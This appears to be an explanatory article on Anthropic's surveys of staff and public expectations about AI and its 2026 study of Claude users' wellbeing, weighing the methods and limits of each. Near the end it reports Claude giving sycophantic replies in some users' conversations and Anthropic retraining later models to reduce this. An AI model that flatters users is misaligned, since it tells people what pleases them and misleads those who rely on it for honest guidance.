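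*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, describes some limits of the comparison. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel in August and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees and did not weight their answers. Adults could also answer "don't know", as 12% to 21% did depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. If the share of "don't know" answers to the discovery question was in that range, the published figure of 39% means that between 31% and 34% of all the adults who saw the question expected such a discovery. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the published figure rose to 44%.

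Staff and the public had similar views of what AI can do now, but they disagreed about how capable it will become and how much time it saves. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of staff. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of American workers did. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore found little sign that the groups disagree about how capable AI would affect employment.

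Anthropic also put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the growth they implied for the American economy in 2030. The median was 5.4% a year for the public and 17.1% for staff, according to Park. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the economist Ben Moll thinks such high expectations come from AI insiders extending what they see in their own corner of the technology industry to the whole economy. The gap in time savings fits this explanation, because a programmer at an AI company may gain far more from AI than an accountant elsewhere. But staff also build and use the newest models every day, so they may be better informed about what AI will be able to do, such as make a Nobel-level discovery, even if Moll is right about growth.

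The December interviews included no comparable question, so they don't show whether Claude users' expectations are closer to the staff's or the public's. But the people who designed the interviews and selected the quotations work at a company where nine in ten employees expect AI to reach that level within a few years. They may read an answer about an AI that cures diseases as a forecast, while most of the public may read it as a distant hope.

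## December 2026: the follow-up study of users' wellbeing

When Anthropic published the December 2025 interviews in March 2026, it promised a further interview study on whether Claude makes people's lives better over time. It released the results on 2 December 2026 as *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026). The main finding was that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The study leaves open whether Claude improves people's lives, because everyone in it used Claude.

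### How the study worked

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the 47-page report. It measured four parts of wellbeing:

- life satisfaction
- capability, or how confident people are in their skills
- self-knowledge, or how well people know their own thoughts and how they make decisions
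- relationships, or how connected they feel to other people

These measures are based on self-determination theory, which psychologists have used since the 1980s (凤凰网, *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？*, 2026). According to the theory, people do well when they feel competent, act by their own choice and have close ties to others.

Anthropic combined the survey answers with AI-led interviews and records of each person's use of Claude. This let it compare what people said with what they did and measure some people twice, neither of which was possible with the December interviews.

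In March, about 70% of Claude users said their lives were going well or very well, roughly the same share as among Americans and people worldwide in the World Values Survey. But if Claude users earn more than average, they might be expected to be more satisfied than the public, so similar results don't rule out that AI has harmed them.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, notes that Anthropic wrote its own questions. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera that it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures", meaning questions that earlier research has shown to measure what they are meant to measure. Only 28% of the March group answered in September. If people who had come to like Claude less or were having a bad year were less likely to reply, the reported changes over six months look better than the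 real ones.

### Deliberate use and amount of use

Anthropic scored people out of 5 on *intentionality*, which covers whether they use AI on purpose and feel in control of their use. About 86% said using AI was a choice they had thought about, and 76% felt in control of how much they used it, but 38% sometimes turned to it out of habit. The average score did not change significantly by September, although people agreed less than before that their use was deliberate and under control.

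People with higher intentionality scored higher on all four measures. The last two columns translate each correlation into more familiar terms, assuming that scores follow a bell curve:

| Measure | Correlation with intentionality | Variation the two scores share | Chance that someone in the more deliberate half is also in the higher-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% | 62% |
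| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| Capability | 0.21 | 4% | 57% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% | 55% |

If there were no link, the last column would be 50%. How deliberately someone uses AI is therefore weakly related to how well they know their own mind and almost unrelated to how satisfied they are with life.

The amount of use was even less informative. Minutes on Claude.ai, active days, number of conversations and time since joining had almost no correlation with any of the four measures. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not have significantly lower wellbeing either, but the top 1% is only about 22 people. In a group that small, a gap of less than about 0.4 standard deviations would not be statistically significant, though a gap of nearly that size could matter a good deal to those users. Heavier users of Claude Code were slightly more satisfied with life, which Anthropic thinks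 could be because people with higher incomes can afford to use it more.

The comparison between deliberate use and amount of use is not quite fair. People rated their intentionality and their wellbeing in the same survey, and some people give themselves high marks for everything. When Anthropic adjusted for this, deliberate use was still clearly linked to self-knowledge and relationships, but its links to capability and life satisfaction weakened. The questions also overlap. Someone who says they rely on their own judgement when making decisions, which counts as self-knowledge, will probably also say that using AI was their own considered choice.

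The usage figures came from Anthropic's records, which cover only Claude. A person who spends four hours a day on ChatGPT and ten minutes on Claude would count as a light user. Errors like this push a correlation towards zero, so the amount of AI people use could matter more than the study suggests.

The records of how people used Claude are better evidence that the kind of use matters, because they don't depend on self-ratings. Those who felt more capable used Claude more for work and more often handed it whole tasks. They were also less hostile to it and received fewer sycophantic replies. Men who used a larger share of their conversations for emotional support tended to feel less capable. Anthropic found no clear link among women, though the difference between the sexes could be due to chance.

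### Age, lost skills and resignation

Capability was the only measure that changed significantly between March and September. Its average fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, equivalent to nine in every 100 people dropping a full point while the rest stayed the same. Testing four measures at the usual 5% threshold will produce at least one false alarm up to about 19% of the time, so a small drop in one measure is weak evidence of a real change on its own.

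The drop among people aged 18 to 24 was 0.27 points, three times the average, which makes it harder to dismiss. According to 凤凰网, scores also slipped among those aged 25 to 34, held steady among those aged 35 to 54, and rose slightly among those aged 55 and over. Young adults also used AI the least deliberately, with an average intentionality score of 3.54, compared with 4.50 for people aged 65 and over. Anthropic suggests that older people fit AI into their existing working habits. Claude rated 75% of the youngest group as positive about AI, compared with 89% of those aged 55 and over.

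凤凰网 goes too far in telling its readers that AI should not take the blame for the drop in capability. It cites the fact that people who increased their use of Claude felt slightly more capable, but comparing heavier with lighter users can't show how any of them would have felt without AI. Anthropic more cautiously said it had found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the drop. It also pointed out that many young people start a course or a new job in September, which could make anyone feel less capable for a while.

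In 535 interviews about capability, people described 1,221 changes in their skills. Four in five had improved or gained at least one skill, 29% had handed one over to AI, and 15% had partly lost one. Loss was again more common among the young, with 25% of people aged 18 to 24 describing it, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. In the December interviews, only 8% of respondents had seen cognitive atrophy firsthand, but those interviews did not focus on skills.

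Users described changes to the same skill differently. Of 125 remarks about writing code line by line, 31% described it as newly gained, 32% as handed over to AI and 17% as getting worse. Anthropic attributes this to AI bringing beginners into programming while experienced programmers stop practising. Many of the gains might be lost without AI, since 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on it, compared with 39% for improved skills.

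People who had handed over or lost a skill did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that they may count AI's abilities as part of their own. If so, the capability score can stay high while people lose the skills that teachers and lawyers worried about in the December interviews. Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, so the study can't show how often this happens.

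Anthropic also looked at whether people felt that AI extended their abilities or felt resigned to it, accepting it reluctantly because they saw no alternative. One resigned participant missed writing code by hand but thought there was no going back. 虎嗅网 reports that people who felt extended by AI had slightly higher wellbeing, while resigned people tended to have lower wellbeing. Resignation may not be the cause of the lower wellbeing, since a person whose job is going badly might well feel resigned about many things, including AI.

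### What could explain the link

Deliberate use may improve wellbeing, for example because people who decide in advance what they want from AI waste less time on it. Wellbeing could also affect how deliberately people use AI. Most of the explanations Anthropic suggests are of this second kind: people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and people who feel cut off from others may open a chatbot by reflex when they could have asked a friend.

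A third factor could also produce the link between intentionality and self-knowledge without either affecting the other. Age is one candidate, because older people used AI more deliberately and may also know their own minds better. Comparing people of the same age would account for age, but not for factors that Anthropic did not measure.

Anthropic could use its two surveys to check whether people who used AI more deliberately in March had gained more wellbeing by September. That would help establish which came first, but something else, such as a secure job, could still cause both. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of users to write down what they want before each session with AI, give the other half an equally long but irrelevant task, and measure everyone's wellbeing before and after. If only the first half improved, deliberate use would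 be the likely cause. To test the reverse, researchers could give a random half a programme known to improve wellbeing and see whether those people began to use AI more deliberately.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (an estimated effect of -0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to AI. Most participants (84.4%) had used AI mainly for productivity rather than for company. Some said that without AI they had asked other people for help.

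This result seriously challenges the idea that the amount of use doesn't matter. A correlation near zero can hide a real effect if, for instance, AI reduces people's social contact but the heaviest users have busy jobs that already give them more of it. The two studies also compared different things, since giving up all AI is a much bigger change than using Claude for fewer minutes. The experiment isn't conclusive either, because participants knew they had given up AI and some may have made a point of seeing friends.

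Faisal cites a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to experience moderate depression, and contrasts it with Anthropic's finding that Claude users are about as satisfied with their lives as everyone else. The correlation doesn't prove that AI use causes depression, since depression may lead people to use AI more. Both findings can also be true, because a group with average life satisfaction can still include more depressed people than usual.

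### Young people and AI companions

Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness in an online survey that Gallup ran with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. The survey covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice.

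Gallup warned that it could not tell whether lonely young people turn to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link. The kind of friends a person has could be one such circumstance. Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, and those who often talked online with strangers or online-only friends were lonelier.

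About 93% of everyone surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person, so most young people with an AI companion also had human company. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries the usual rating was medium.

Anthropic's participants were older, and few of them described AI replacing people. In 578 interviews about relationships, 48% said AI had not changed theirs. Another 10% used it to handle their emotions or understand other people, and 8% used it to prepare for conversations. But 4% used AI in place of some emotional exchanges with other people. And 7% had begun asking AI for help they would once have sought from a person, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues' participants did when they gave up AI.

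Gallup's result is consistent with the December interviews, where emotional support and dependence appeared together. Both suggest that researchers should study companionship separately from other uses. Most users go to AI for work or information, so an average over all uses could easily miss harm to a small group of lonely people.

### What Anthropic did with the findings

Anthropic had said it would use the interviews to improve Claude. *Societal Impacts*, the web page of the Anthropic team that ran the interviews, mentions changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements as results of the team's research, but does not name any change made because of the interviews.

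The best-documented change is in sycophancy, which respondents had worried about. Anthropic studied how people ask Claude for personal guidance in about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. It then added training data on such guidance for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. This work drew on ordinary conversations, so Anthropic might have done it without the interviews.

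The wellbeing study found that in spring, 8% of women's conversations with Claude and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies, according to 虎嗅网. The gap arose partly because women and men used Claude for different things. Averaged by user, it was 6.1 percentage points, but it shrank to 2.3 once Anthropic accounted for the type of conversation. By September the rates had fallen to 1% for women and 0.5% for men, which Anthropic credits partly to its work on the models. People may also have been asking about different things by then.

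Anyone with access to both models can check part of this by asking Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the same questions about relationships and counting how often each one flatters the user, though the result will depend on what they count as flattery. Outsiders can't check the rates in private conversations. They also can't check whether the interviews influenced the decision to retrain Claude unless Anthropic publishes a record of which findings led to which changes.

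Other projects address the same worries, again without a documented link to the interviews. 9to5Mac's *Claude AI may ask you if you’re using it too much* describes a trial feature that helps people reflect on their use of Claude and may prompt them to use it less. Anthropic could test whether encouraging deliberate use improves wellbeing by offering the feature to a random half of users first.

Anthropic is also giving $5 million in grants for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Recipients get access to Anthropic's models and will publish their tests for any developer to use. The grants could address Allem's complaint about home-made questions, but they would not open the wellbeing study to outside analysis. When Anthropic described its pilot with outside research groups, it acknowledged that AI companies often publish analyses that address their own questions instead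 of the researchers'. It could extend that pilot to the wellbeing data and let outsiders test, for example, whether the link with deliberate use holds among people of the same age and income.
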